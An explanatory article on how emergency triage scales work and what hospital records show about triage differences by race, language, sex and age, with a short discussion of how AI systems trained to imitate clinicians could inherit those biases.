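# Bias in human emergency triage and what AI systems inherit by imitating it

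## How emergency triage works and when a difference in scores is a bias

Emergency triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care when staff cannot treat everyone at once. The practice began on Napoleonic battlefields and spread to civilian medicine early in the twentieth century. In hospital emergency departments today, a nurse usually triages patients within minutes of their arrival and records each patient's urgency as a level on a standard scale. Americans made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, so even a small, consistent skew in those levels affects many people.

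Studies have found that triage levels differ by patients' age, sex, race and language. These findings matter to software developers as well as hospitals, because some AI systems learn triage from clinicians' past decisions. Whether such a system also learns a bias depends partly on where nurses use judgement in triage, and partly on which differences should count as bias.

### One patient through the Emergency Severity Index

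Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The current, fifth version is in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which gives four questions for the nurse to answer in a fixed order.

Suppose a 62-year-old smoker with high blood pressure walks in with chest pain. The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. The handbook lists what qualifies (intubation, defibrillation, blood, drugs such as epinephrine) and excludes diagnostic tests, however urgent. If the patient has a systolic blood pressure of 80 and signs of poor circulation, the nurse assigns level 1 and skips the remaining triage questions.

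If the patient is stable for the moment, the nurse turns to risk. Active chest pain that is "suspicious for acute coronary syndrome", meaning a heart attack or a threatened one, puts the patient at level 2. The level therefore depends largely on whether the nurse finds the pain suspicious, and most chest pain has another cause. *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients* (Casarin, Pirot and colleagues, 2022) reports on 505 people who came to a Brussels emergency department with chest pain. Of these, 85 had acute coronary syndrome, 125 had muscle or joint pain, and 195 had pain that doctors never explained. An abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG) also puts the patient at level 2, but a normal one does not rule out a heart attack. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at this step.

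A nurse who thinks the pain is probably muscular then predicts how many types of resource the patient will use before a doctor can decide where the patient goes next. Two blood tests count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more types, level 4 for one, and level 5 for none.

The last question concerns vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse must reconsider the patient's triage level and may raise it to level 2. In one of the Emergency Nurses Association's worked cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3. In another, a 72-year-old with lung disease and an infected cat bite moves up to level 2. Her lung disease alone could explain her abnormal readings, but her steroid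 medication may be hiding a serious infection.

The rules set the order of the questions, the list of interventions, the way to count resources and the vital-sign limits. The nurse judges whether to suspect a serious condition, predicts how many resources the patient will need, and decides how much weight to give an unusual reading. Assessing pain involves both rules and judgment. The nurse should consider level 2 when a patient rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, but must also check that rating against what they observe, and may leave someone with a very painful broken bone to wait.

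Experience changes how people fill these gaps. For *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs* (2024), Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues interviewed ten triage nurses at three French hospitals and found that novices kept closer to the guidelines while veterans also used intuition and "gut feelings". This does not necessarily make veterans safer. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a study in which more experienced nurses tended to set the level too low and less experienced ones too high.

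### One level is not the same step on every scale

The Manchester Triage System, which hospitals use in Britain and several other European countries, depends less on the nurse's forecast. As *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* describes it, the nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts to match the main complaint, then reads down a ranked list of signs such as "Airway compromise" or "Severe pain". The first sign that fits sets the urgency level. The nurse still uses judgement to choose the chart, and can overrule the result if they disagree with it, according to *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*.

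France has its own scale, the French Emergency Nurses Classification in Hospital, or FRENCH. For chest pain, it relies on vital signs and an ECG that a physician reads. In the version that Casarin and colleagues describe, abnormal vital signs or an ECG that points to acute coronary syndrome put the patient in category 1. Patients with a normal ECG go in category 3 if they have typical heart pain and category 4 if the pain is atypical.

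| Level | ESI | Manchester (British version), longest wait | FRENCH, longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | None | None |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | Stable, two or more types of resource | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 | Stable, one type of resource | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |

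On the Manchester scale, scoring a patient 3 instead of 2 allows a wait six times as long. The ESI sets no waiting times. Scoring a patient 4 instead of 3 on the ESI may mean only that the nurse expected a blood test and no X-ray, whereas a 3 instead of a 2 means that the nurse did not see the patient as high-risk. An average gap of a fraction of an ESI level does not show which of these happened. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that ESI levels are ranks and cannot be meaningfully averaged.

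*FRENCH versus ESI* (Aubrion, Clanet and colleagues, 2022) compares triage under the stricter FRENCH scale and under the ESI. Sixteen experienced French nurses had a short training in both scales, then rated 60 written cases on each. They matched the scale designers' answers on 60% of the FRENCH cases and 53% of the ESI cases, and rated the patient as less urgent than the designers did on 18% and 36%. The comparison is uneven because 26 of the ESI cases belonged in the top two levels, against 13 of the FRENCH cases, and the nurses had trained in a system that gives them less discretion than American nurses have. Still, they missed the expected ESI answer nearly half the time with the handbook open and no real patient to distract them, so any effect of a patient's race or sex is in addition to a lot of ordinary disagreement.

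### Undertriage, overtriage and their unequal costs

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the illness or injury warrants. Overtriage is the opposite error, and mistriage covers both. The same terms apply to field triage, in which dispatchers and ambulance crews decide how urgently to send help, whom to treat first and which hospital to use. In field triage, researchers usually count seriously injured patients as undertriaged if crews take them to a hospital that is not a trauma centre.

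Overtriage uses up beds and staff, which spreads a small harm across everyone else in the waiting room, while undertriage harms the one patient who is least able to wait. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured delays for undertriaged patients at 21 Californian emergency departments. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, about half of whom came in with chest pain, the undertriaged waited 17.6 minutes longer for an order for heart-slowing medication and 64 minutes longer to leave the department for definitive care. Earlier studies put the death rate from the most dangerous of these tears at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33.3 minutes longer for an order for blood-pressure drugs, though doctors are less sure how much early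 treatment helps them.

Patients with a major heart attack, by contrast, lost almost no time when the nurse undertriaged them. All 21 departments had a standing rule that nurses get a rapid ECG for possible heart attacks, so the decision did not depend on the nurse's judgement. The order typically went in within five minutes whatever the triage level.

Undertriage is much more dangerous than overtriage, so a hospital can make mistakes equally often with two groups of patients and still treat one much worse. This can happen when most of the errors in one group are overtriage and most in the other are undertriage.

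### When a difference is a bias

A disparity is a difference in triage between groups of patients, whatever its cause. A bias is a difference in triage between patients with the same medical need. Disparities are easy to find in hospital records, but showing that one is a bias requires an argument about need, which differs for each patient characteristic.

Age can properly change a patient's urgency, because the same reading can be more worrying in an older patient. *The 2023 WSES guidelines on the management of trauma*, from the World Society of Emergency Surgery, cite an analysis of about 900,000 trauma patients that looked for the systolic pressure below which doctors should be concerned. It was 85 mmHg for patients aged 18 to 35, 96 up to the age of 64, and 117 for the elderly. A reading of 100 is therefore a warning sign in a 75-year-old but not in a 25-year-old. *Under-triage of older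 trauma patients in prehospital care* reports that raising the limit for older patients from 90 to 110 cut undertriage by 4% but increased overtriage by 4%.

Nurses may also consider age for reasons other than urgency. Some nurses interviewed by Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues said that in busy periods they might move elderly patients up the queue to spare them hours in a corridor. The motive is kind, but it gives two patients with the same medical need different places in the queue. In a hospital's records, this looks the same as a proper allowance for frailty.

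Differences by sex are harder to judge. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to pay close attention to women with possible heart trouble, who may report fatigue or nausea instead of the classic pain, and pregnancy changes the meaning of many symptoms. Casarin and colleagues, by contrast, tested a modified FRENCH scale that could give men higher priority. It moved patients with a normal ECG up to category 2 if they had one major risk factor for heart disease or four minor ones, and the minor ones included being male, being 60 or older, smoking and high blood pressure. The 62-year-old smoker from earlier has three of these as a woman and four as a man. With a normal ECG, the man should see a doctor within 20 minutes and the woman within 60 or 120. The modified scale caught more of the true cardiac cases (75% against 61%) but raised more false alarms, with no significant gain in overall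 accuracy. Whether its treatment of women is a bias depends on whether being male really adds that much risk once the nurse knows the other factors, and a researcher has to settle that before interpreting a gap in scores between men and women.

Patients with the same symptoms, vital signs and history should get the same triage priority regardless of race. Even where risk differs between racial groups, a nurse can usually act on a medical fact more directly tied to the danger. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that Black women in the United States die from pregnancy-related causes at more than twice the overall rate, but its rule for nurses is based on pregnancy and blood pressure. Nurses in the French interviews improperly relied on beliefs about groups instead of assessing the person. They spoke of a "Mediterranean syndrome", a label for patients they consider theatrical about pain,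 and felt that members of some other communities never come in without good reason.

A patient's language should not affect triage either, but it can do harm even when the nurse holds no such belief. Nurses using the ESI identify high-risk patients partly by interview and judge severe pain partly by what the patient reports, so someone who cannot explain when the pain started, or how bad it is, may look less ill than they are. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as treating "clinically identical presentations" differently without clinical justification. By that definition, a nurse who responds correctly to a garbled history has shown no bias. The patient still receives a lower priority than they medically need, and an interpreter would help more than teaching the nurse about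 prejudice.

Version 5 of the ESI added some of these concerns to its instructions for nurses. The Emergency Nurses Association acknowledges that some practice cases in the previous edition reinforced bias, particularly over sepsis and anxiety. It also dropped two questions from the high-risk step because nurses in crowded departments had been basing triage levels on the number of free beds. In a new passage on bias and stigma, it warns that nurses can overlook critical signs because of assumptions about race, age and gender, or about patients who have a psychiatric history, use drugs or are seen by staff as "difficult". It recommends that nurses reflect on their own biases, but cites no study in which doing so changed the levels they gave.

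### What to measure against, and why designers copy people

Nobody can look up the correct triage level for a real patient, so every study has to choose how to judge the assigned level. Some use later treatment and outcome. For example, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' levels with the care that hospital records show patients went on to receive. Others use a second expert's rating, either of the patient's chart or of a written case. Studies that use paired cases don't need a correct level. Researchers present the same case twice, changing only the patient's group, and check whether the assigned level changes.

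The missing answer also explains the appeal of imitation, which means training or steering a model to make the decisions that chosen people made or would make. These people may be all of a hospital's nurses, through their records, or a few trusted individuals. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made the case for copying trusted experts in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced a research programme that began with battlefield triage. Conventional testing needs people to agree on the right outcome, but trusted decision-makers disagree in the hardest cases. DARPA based its approach on medical imaging. Radiologists differ over where the edge of an organ lies, so engineers accept a program's outline if it falls within the spread of outlines that experts draw. Applied to triage, the same test would accept any choice within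 the range of what trusted medics choose. That is reasonable where the medics differ for good reasons. But if they all tend to rate the same kind of patient too low, a model that does the same passes the test.

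## Race, ethnicity and language in hospital triage records

Emergency departments record the triage level the nurse gave each patient and the care that followed. These records cover millions of visits, but they are imperfect evidence of bias because the care also depended on human decisions, and doctors may not treat all groups alike.

In the largest study, a 2023 evaluation of the ESI, Sax and colleagues worked out how often nurses chose the right triage level. They used 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that insures most of the patients it treats. Nurses there used version 4 of the scale at the time.

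### How the Kaiser study decided which level was right

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules for deducing each patient's correct triage level from their later treatment, because nobody could triage five million people a second time.

The researchers first sorted treatments into four grades of seriousness. The top grade is lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator, a blood transfusion or admission to intensive care. The second grade includes the same care given later, along with a list of urgent drugs. They then compared each patient's treatment with the triage level the nurse had assigned. They counted a level 3 patient as undertriaged if the patient went on to receive anything from the top two grades, a level 4 patient if they used two or more types of resource or had to stay in hospital, and a level 5 patient if they used any resource at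 all. They counted a level 2 or 3 patient as overtriaged if the patient used fewer than two types of resource.

Suppose a nurse thinks a man's chest pain may be serious and assigns him level 2. He has a blood test and an X-ray, both normal, and goes home. Under the rules, level 2 was correct because he used two types of resource. A woman with a very painful broken wrist might also get level 2, which the ESI allows for severe pain. If she needs only an X-ray, tablets and a splint, she counts as overtriaged under the same rules, because tablets and splints do not count as resources.

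The team checked the finished rules on 200 patient records. Two clinicians read each record without knowing the rules' result, and they agreed with the rules 96% of the time. Disagreements usually arose from something that records capture poorly, such as pain or a patient's social difficulties. But these clinicians had helped to write the rules, so the check shows that the rules do what their designers intended and is weaker evidence that other experts would accept them.

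By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. The low undertriage rate partly reflects how few patients are critically ill. Among patients who received care in the top two grades, nurses had put only 66% on level 1 or 2, and the rest had waited with a middle or low priority. These errors varied widely in severity. Some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs had been put on level 4, but the most common urgent drug among undertriaged level 3 patients was concentrated sugar for low blood glucose.

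### Race in the Kaiser figures

Sax and colleagues report how many patients in each group nurses triaged correctly, too high or too low, and the crude rates in this table come from those counts. The adjusted risks compare each group with White patients, or with people whose primary language is English, after allowing for age, sex, neighbourhood poverty, chronic illness, vital signs, hospital and several other factors.

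| Patients | Undertriage | Overtriage | Adjusted risk of undertriage | Adjusted risk of overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| English as primary language | 3.3% | 29.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Another primary language | 3.3% | 28.0% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The adjusted risks compare each kind of error with correct triage alone, excluding cases of the opposite error. Without adjustment, the same calculation puts Black patients' risk of undertriage at 1.45 times that of White patients, and their risk of overtriage at 1.34 times. Adjustment removes more than half of the excess undertriage and most of the excess overtriage, but Black patients' risk of undertriage is still 18% higher. The gap is wider between Black men and White women, with Black men having a 41%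 higher risk.

Hispanic patients were mistriaged somewhat more often than White patients before adjustment, but the difference disappeared once the figures were adjusted. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists them among the groups with higher adjusted rates.

The adjustment does not include the patient's main complaint. If Black patients more often came with problems that are hard to triage, part of the 18% would reflect that difference rather than nurses treating similar patients differently.

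Undertriage and overtriage were both more common among Black patients. If nurses had simply taken Black patients' illnesses less seriously, they should have undertriaged them more and overtriaged them less. Nurses may have found it harder to judge how ill Black patients were, and so made both errors more often. Or they may have underrated how ill Black patients were, and doctors may then have ordered fewer tests for them, which would make some correct triage levels look too urgent.

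### How unequal testing distorts the results

Measuring triage errors by the treatment patients receive works only if doctors test and treat equally ill patients alike. Suppose nurses put 100 Black and 100 White patients on level 4, but 20 in each group belong on level 3 because they need both a blood test and an X-ray. The nurses have made the same number of mistakes with each group. If doctors order both tests for all 20 of these White patients but only 10 of the 20 Black patients who need them, the undertriage rate under the Kaiser rules is 20% for White patients and 10% for Black patients.

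Now suppose that the nurses are biased and 30 of the 100 Black patients on level 4 belong on level 3. Doctors again order both tests for half of those 30. The measured rate for Black patients is 15%, still lower than the 20% for White patients. Nurses and doctors have both treated Black patients worse, yet triage appears to favour them in the data.

Unequal testing has the opposite effect on overtriage. If 80 of 100 patients on level 3 need two types of test and all 80 get them, measured overtriage is 20%. If doctors order both tests for only 40 of the 80, measured overtriage rises to 60%, even though the nurses' decisions are the same. A doctor who cannot get a clear history may also order an extra scan to be safe, which makes the nurse's level look not urgent enough.

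The nurse's triage decision can also affect which tests a patient gets. Before a doctor arrives, nurses often order some tests for patients they consider urgent. A patient given a low urgency level may therefore have fewer tests, which then seems to confirm that the low level was right.

There is good evidence that testing differs by race. Zhang, Carabello and colleagues (2020), in *Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes Among Adults*, analysed 247,989 adult visits from a US government survey that samples about 300 emergency departments a year. They compared Black and White patients at the same triage level, adjusting for age, insurance, vital signs and other factors. An odds ratio below 1 means that an outcome was less common among Black patients. The ratios were 0.84 for any scan or X-ray and 0.96 for a blood test, but 1.14 for admission to intensive care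 and 1.26 for death in the emergency department or hospital. Black patients therefore appear less ill than White patients at the same triage level when illness is measured by tests, but more ill when it is measured by intensive care admissions or deaths. Deaths are rare, however, and also depend on the care patients receive after triage.

If Kaiser's doctors under-tested Black patients, as doctors did nationally, the study overstates how often nurses overtriaged Black patients and understates how often they undertriaged them. Overtriage at levels 2 and 3 depends entirely on how many types of resource the patient used, so missing tests would make more Black patients look overtriaged. Undertriage also depends heavily on doctors' choices. Only a third of the undertriaged patients met the researchers' stricter definition, which for patients on levels 3 and 4 requires care from the top two grades.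 Most of the others were on level 4 or 5 and counted because they stayed in hospital, had less urgent treatment or had more tests than their level allows for. Missing tests would hide some of these cases among Black patients, so their true excess risk of undertriage is probably larger than 18%, which makes that finding firmer than the one on overtriage.

### Patients with the same complaint

Another approach compares the triage levels given to patients with similar problems. This avoids having to decide which level was correct, but it works only if the patients really are similar.

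Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, studied 249,829 adult visits to seven emergency departments in the north-eastern United States for chest pain, shortness of breath, abdominal pain, nausea or vomiting, or a fall. Among patients with chest pain, the average ESI level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. Higher levels are less urgent. Averages of ESI levels are hard to interpret, but almost all these patients were on level 2 or 3. If the whole difference between Black and White patients lay between those two levels, seven more Black patients than White patients in every hundred would be on level 3 instead of level 2, and so lose their priority for a bed.

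The gap between Black and White patients varied by complaint. It was largest for falls, at 0.20 of a triage level. For shortness of breath, both groups averaged 2.70.

The comparisons are simple tests of averages that don't adjust for other differences between the groups, including large differences in age. The median age was 56 for White patients, 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Some of the gap is probably proper triage, since chest pain or a fall is more dangerous at 75 than at 35. When the researchers repeated the analysis for patients under 50, the gap between Black and White patients halved for falls (from 0.20 to 0.10) but hardly changed for chest pain (from 0.07 to 0.06), so age explains much of the difference for some complaints and little for others.

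Joseph and colleagues also measured how much work doctors did for each patient, using the units American doctors bill in, which rise with tests and procedures. Doctors did about 22% more work for Black patients with chest pain than for White patients, although the Black patients were younger on average and nurses had rated them less urgent. On its face, this is strong evidence that nurses underestimated the Black patients' urgency.

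*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, conflicts with this finding. It covered the same five complaints at a single city teaching hospital. Nurses there also rated Black and Hispanic patients less urgent than White patients, by 0.16 and 0.15 of a level for chest pain, but doctors did less work for both groups for all five complaints. If doctors' work is the measure of urgency, nurses underrated Black patients at the seven departments and may have rated them correctly at the single hospital. It is at least as likely that nurses behaved similarly in both places and doctors behaved differently. The 2023 paper notes the conflict but does not resolve it.

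*Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system*, a study of one hospital in St Paul, Minnesota, controls better for age. Researchers matched 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 by White patients on complaint, age group, sex, insurance type, time of arrival and whether the patient had an abnormal vital sign. Nurses assigned 59.8% of the Black patients to levels 1 to 3, compared with 67.0% of the White patients. Hardly any patients in the matched group were on level 1 or 2, so in practice the nurses were choosing between levels 3 and 4 by predicting what resources each patient would need. However, the researchers excluded White patients who needed a translator but kept Black patients who did, so language may account for some of the difference.

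Despite their less urgent triage levels, Black patients in St Paul reached a bed or recliner three and a half minutes sooner than White patients on average. Nurses sent them more often to the hospital's fast-track area, which was for patients who could sit in a recliner. The disadvantage may have been that they were less likely to see a doctor, since physician assistants and nurse practitioners ran the fast track, while doctors treated most patients in the main department.

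### Differences between nurses

Hospitals and nurses differ in how strictly they score, which can create a racial gap even if every nurse treats all patients alike, because Black patients may more often see nurses who give everyone less urgent levels. Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015), in *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, addressed this with records from 22 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The records covered 359,642 visits by patients with painful or inflammatory conditions and showed which of 774 nurses had triaged each one. Their statistical model gives each nurse a separate baseline, so it largely compares patients seen by the same nurse. It also accounts for repeat visits by the same patient, age, heart rate, breathing rate, pain score and diagnoses of substance abuse.

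Before any adjustment, nurses put 54% of Black patients and 45% of White patients on level 4 or 5. In the adjusted model, nurses rated Black men 0.08 levels less urgent than White men, and Black women 0.03 levels less urgent than White women. Veterans have equal access to these hospitals and all speak English, so insurance and language are unlikely explanations. The model lacks other relevant facts, such as blood pressure and the details of the complaint, and the researchers could not check which levels were right. They state that their results do not establish error or racist motives.

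Triage levels varied much more with the nurse than with the patient's race. Nurses accounted for 21% of the variation in levels, compared with 13% for all the patient characteristics in the study. The overall spread of scores suggests that a typical nurse differed from the average by roughly a third of a level, about four times the gap between Black and White men. Some of this variation may come from differences between hospitals, which the published model does not account for separately. The nurses' age, sex and experience did not predict the scores they gave, and the researchers did not know the nurses' race.

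A Boston hospital provides more direct evidence about judgement because its staff can call for urgent help in two ways. A "trigger" depends mainly on fixed criteria, such as an abnormal vital sign or symptoms of a stroke. Staff can also request a "priority assessment" simply because a patient worries them. Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, compared the use of both across 93,728 visits, adjusting for age, sex and ESI level. Black patients had 12% lower odds of a trigger than White patients and 28% lower odds of a priority assessment. The gap was wider where staff had more discretion, as one would expect if bias plays a part. However, the analysis does not adjust for complaint or vital signs, so Black patients may also have had fewer problems that call for either response.

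### Hispanic and Asian patients

The findings for Black adults mostly agree. In the national survey, too, Zhang and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to get one of the two most urgent levels rather than one of the two least urgent. The odds ratio was 0.82 before adjustment, 0.95 after adjustment for age and sex, and 0.93 with every factor included. As in the Kaiser study, the adjustments accounted for most of the raw gap, but a small part remained.

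Results for Hispanic adults differ between studies. In both studies by Joseph and colleagues, nurses rated them less urgent than White patients for every complaint. Nationally, they were slightly more likely than White patients to get an urgent level, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.08. Among veterans, the gap was 0.01 of a level for Hispanic men, with no clear gap for Hispanic women.

Asian adults were more likely than White adults to get an urgent level in the national survey, with an odds ratio of 1.19. Nurses at the seven north-eastern departments rated Asian patients clearly less urgent only when they came in after a fall. In the veterans' records, Asian patients had the worst results of any group before adjustment, with 47% higher odds of a level 4 or 5 than White patients. This difference was no longer significant once Vigil and colleagues adjusted for the nurse and the patient's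 condition.

### Children

Nurses find children harder to triage than adults. In *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), the Kaiser researchers applied a similar method to 1,016,816 visits by children to the same 21 departments. Nurses chose the correct level in only 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%, more than twice the adult rate. After adjustment, undertriage was more common among Black, Hispanic and Asian children than among White children, whereas the adult study had found no such excess among Hispanic or Asian patients.

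National data partly support this pattern. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Care and Health Outcomes* (Zhang, Carabello and colleagues, 2019) reports that Black and Hispanic children were less likely than White children to get one of the two most urgent triage levels, with odds ratios of 0.92 and 0.86 respectively. The paper gives both figures a margin of error of less than 0.01, which is implausibly small for a sample of 78,471 visits. This suggests that the analysis treated the 333 million visits represented by the sample as if researchers had observed each one. The differences may be real, but they are much less certain than the paper implies.

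In *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025) found the reverse at one trauma centre. They counted a child as undertriaged if the nurse chose level 4 or 5 and the child then had to stay in hospital or needed oxygen, intravenous drugs or nebulised drugs. Compared with Black children, White children had 2.1 times the odds of undertriage and Hispanic children 1.7 times. Nurses there may be especially careful with Black children. Doctors may also admit and treat Black children less readily, which would hide undertriage as in the example of the 20 patients. Nationally, Zhang and colleagues found that Black children had lower odds of being admitted (odds ratio 0.72) or having a blood test (0.76) than White children at the same triage level.

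A measure of triage errors that relies less on treatment would help to settle the matter. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, developed such a measure for 74,564 visits by children with mental health or behavioural problems at 15 departments. Their rules consider the child's first vital signs, alertness and pain score as well as treatment. For example, a child assigned to level 3 with a dangerously fast heart rate counts as undertriaged regardless of what the doctors did next.

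Crude undertriage rates were almost identical, at 8.5% for White children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.1% for Hispanic children. After adjustment for hospital, age, time of arrival and other factors, the odds of undertriage were 28% higher for Black children and 46% higher for Hispanic children than for White children. Black and Hispanic children may have gone more often to hospitals where undertriage was rare, which would hide a gap within each hospital from the crude rates. Black children also had 17% higher odds of overtriage than White children. That figure is less reliable because the records did not show which children were a danger to themselves or others, and nurses should assign those children to level 2. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that unequal use of tests and treatment could account for some of the differences.

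### Language and interpreters

Evidence that nurses make more triage mistakes with adults they cannot understand is surprisingly hard to find. At Kaiser, patients whose primary language was not English were undertriaged and overtriaged slightly less often than other patients. Extra testing of these patients cannot explain the lower undertriage rate, because it would have made undertriage look more common.

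Joseph and colleagues found that nurses at the seven north-eastern emergency departments rated patients whose primary language was not English as less urgent for chest pain, abdominal pain and nausea. They suggested that language may contribute to the ethnic differences in triage, but their figures imply that its role is small. About 48% of Hispanic patients had a primary language other than English, compared with 3% of White patients. Among patients with chest pain, Hispanic patients were rated 0.13 of a triage level less urgent than White patients. For language alone to explain that gap, patients whose primary language was not English would have to be rated nearly 0.3 of a level less urgent than other patients. The actual difference was 0.03, though this comparison does not adjust for age.

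Wong-Castillo, Berger and colleagues studied 58,079 visits to a San Francisco hospital where a quarter of patients preferred a language other than English (*Evaluation of Disparities in Emergency Department Admission and Wait Times*, 2025). Nurses put Spanish and English speakers on levels 4 and 5 equally often. But among patients of similar age on the same level, Spanish speakers had 16% higher odds of admission than English speakers, and Chinese speakers had 14% higher odds. Either nurses had missed some serious illness, or doctors admitted some patients because they could not question them properly. The researchers suggest that the hospital's long experience with Spanish speakers may explain the equal triage levels. It had certified bilingual clinicians, and phone or video interpreters available at any hour.

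The evidence is more consistent for children, whose history often comes from a parent. Rojas, Chamberlain and colleagues (2023), in *Undertriage for Children With Caregivers Preferring Languages Other Than English*, examined 114,266 visits that nurses had triaged as level 4 or 5. They counted a child as undertriaged if the child then needed admission or substantial treatment, or came back and was admitted. Undertriage was 3.7% when the caregiver preferred English, 4.6% for Spanish and 5.9% for other languages. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for which nurse did the triage. Berkowitz and colleagues found less undertriage among Black children, but about 50% to 60% higher odds of it for families who preferred a language other than English.

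In the study of children with mental health problems, undertriage was 10.4% for Spanish speakers and 8.3% for English speakers, and Spanish speakers had lower odds of overtriage. This pattern could arise because nurses underestimate how ill Spanish-speaking children are, or because doctors order extra tests for them. The return visits in the study by Rojas and colleagues help distinguish between these explanations, because a child who comes back and needs a hospital bed was probably more ill than the first nurse thought.

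Hospitals often triage patients without an interpreter, though one is the obvious remedy for a language barrier. US law requires hospitals that take federal money to provide language services (Gottlieb, Naveed and colleagues, 2026, *Gaps in Documenting Interpreter Service Utilization Among Emergency Department Clinicians*). Calling an interpreter can take much of the few minutes a nurse has for each patient, so nurses may rely on a relative or cut the interview short. In Kingston, Canada, staff used the telephone interpreting service in 118 of 37,500 visits by patients with limited English (Jimal, Chaplin and Walker, 2022, *Interpretation Services in a Canadian Emergency Department*).

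It is still unclear whether interpreters make triage more accurate. *The Utility of Dot Phrases and SmartPhrases in Improving Physician Documentation* cites only limited evidence that triage decisions differ with interpreter use. *A Reversed Trend* (Greenky, Levine and colleagues, 2019) compared 232,787 visits by children in Atlanta according to whether the family had asked for an interpreter. Those who asked had 7% higher odds of a change in triage status during the visit, and their stays differed in length by less than 1%. These small differences are encouraging, but they do not show what the interpreter contributed, because families who ask for an interpreter differ from those who do not.

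Better records would make triage bias easier to study. *Increased Time to Provider for Patients With a Non-English Language Preference* (Rimawi, Sung and colleagues, 2025) examined 262,203 adult visits to a large urban emergency department. Of the 8,227 patients who told the registration desk that they preferred a language other than English, only 41% had a triage note that mentioned it. A researcher reading the other patients' notes could not tell that the nurse and patient might have struggled to understand each other.

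## Sex and age in hospital triage records

As measured by the Kaiser rules, nurses undertriaged women less often than men, and patients aged 80 and over slightly less often than those under 30. The crude rates in this table come from counts that Sax and colleagues published. The adjusted risks come from the same model as those for race, and compare women with men and older patients with those aged 18 to 29.

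| Patients | Undertriage | Overtriage | Adjusted risk of undertriage | Adjusted risk of overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Aged 18–29 | 3.3% | 41.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 60–69 | 3.7% | 22.6% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Aged 80 and over | 3.0% | 16.6% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Studies of heart attacks, however, have found that nurses underrate the urgency of women's cases, and several studies of older patients have found undertriage too. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different groups of patients.

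### Women who turned out to have a heart attack

Heart attack studies usually start with diagnosed patients and look back at their triage levels. *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction* (Mnatzaganian, Braitberg and colleagues) did this for 4,859 people at three hospitals in Victoria, Australia, between 2008 and 2014.

| Patients with a first heart attack | On the two most urgent levels | Came in with chest pain | Average wait for a doctor |
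|---|---|---|---|
| Men of 50 or under | 77.1% | 86.2% | 31 minutes |
| Women of 50 or under | 65.1% | 84.0% | 49 minutes |
| Men over 50 | 67.0% | 80.1% | 46 minutes |
| Women over 50 | 53.0% | 71.2% | 65 minutes |

Nurses put nearly half of older women on one of the three less urgent levels, the largest share of any group. The common explanation that women's heart attacks more often come without chest pain accounts for little of the gap among younger patients. Younger women were only 2.2 percentage points less likely than younger men to have chest pain. Even if nurses had put every patient with chest pain, and nobody else, on the top two levels, the gap in triage would have been 2.2 points instead of 12. Among older patients, the difference in chest pain accounts for at most 9 points of the 14-point gap.

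These triage figures are unadjusted, and only 175 of the patients were younger women. The older women were also, on average, about six years older than the older men. "Chest pain" covers everything from crushing pain to a vague ache, so women's pain may still have looked less typical. However, the study includes only heart attacks that doctors recognised in the emergency department. If doctors missed women's heart attacks more often than men's, the true gap in triage could be wider.

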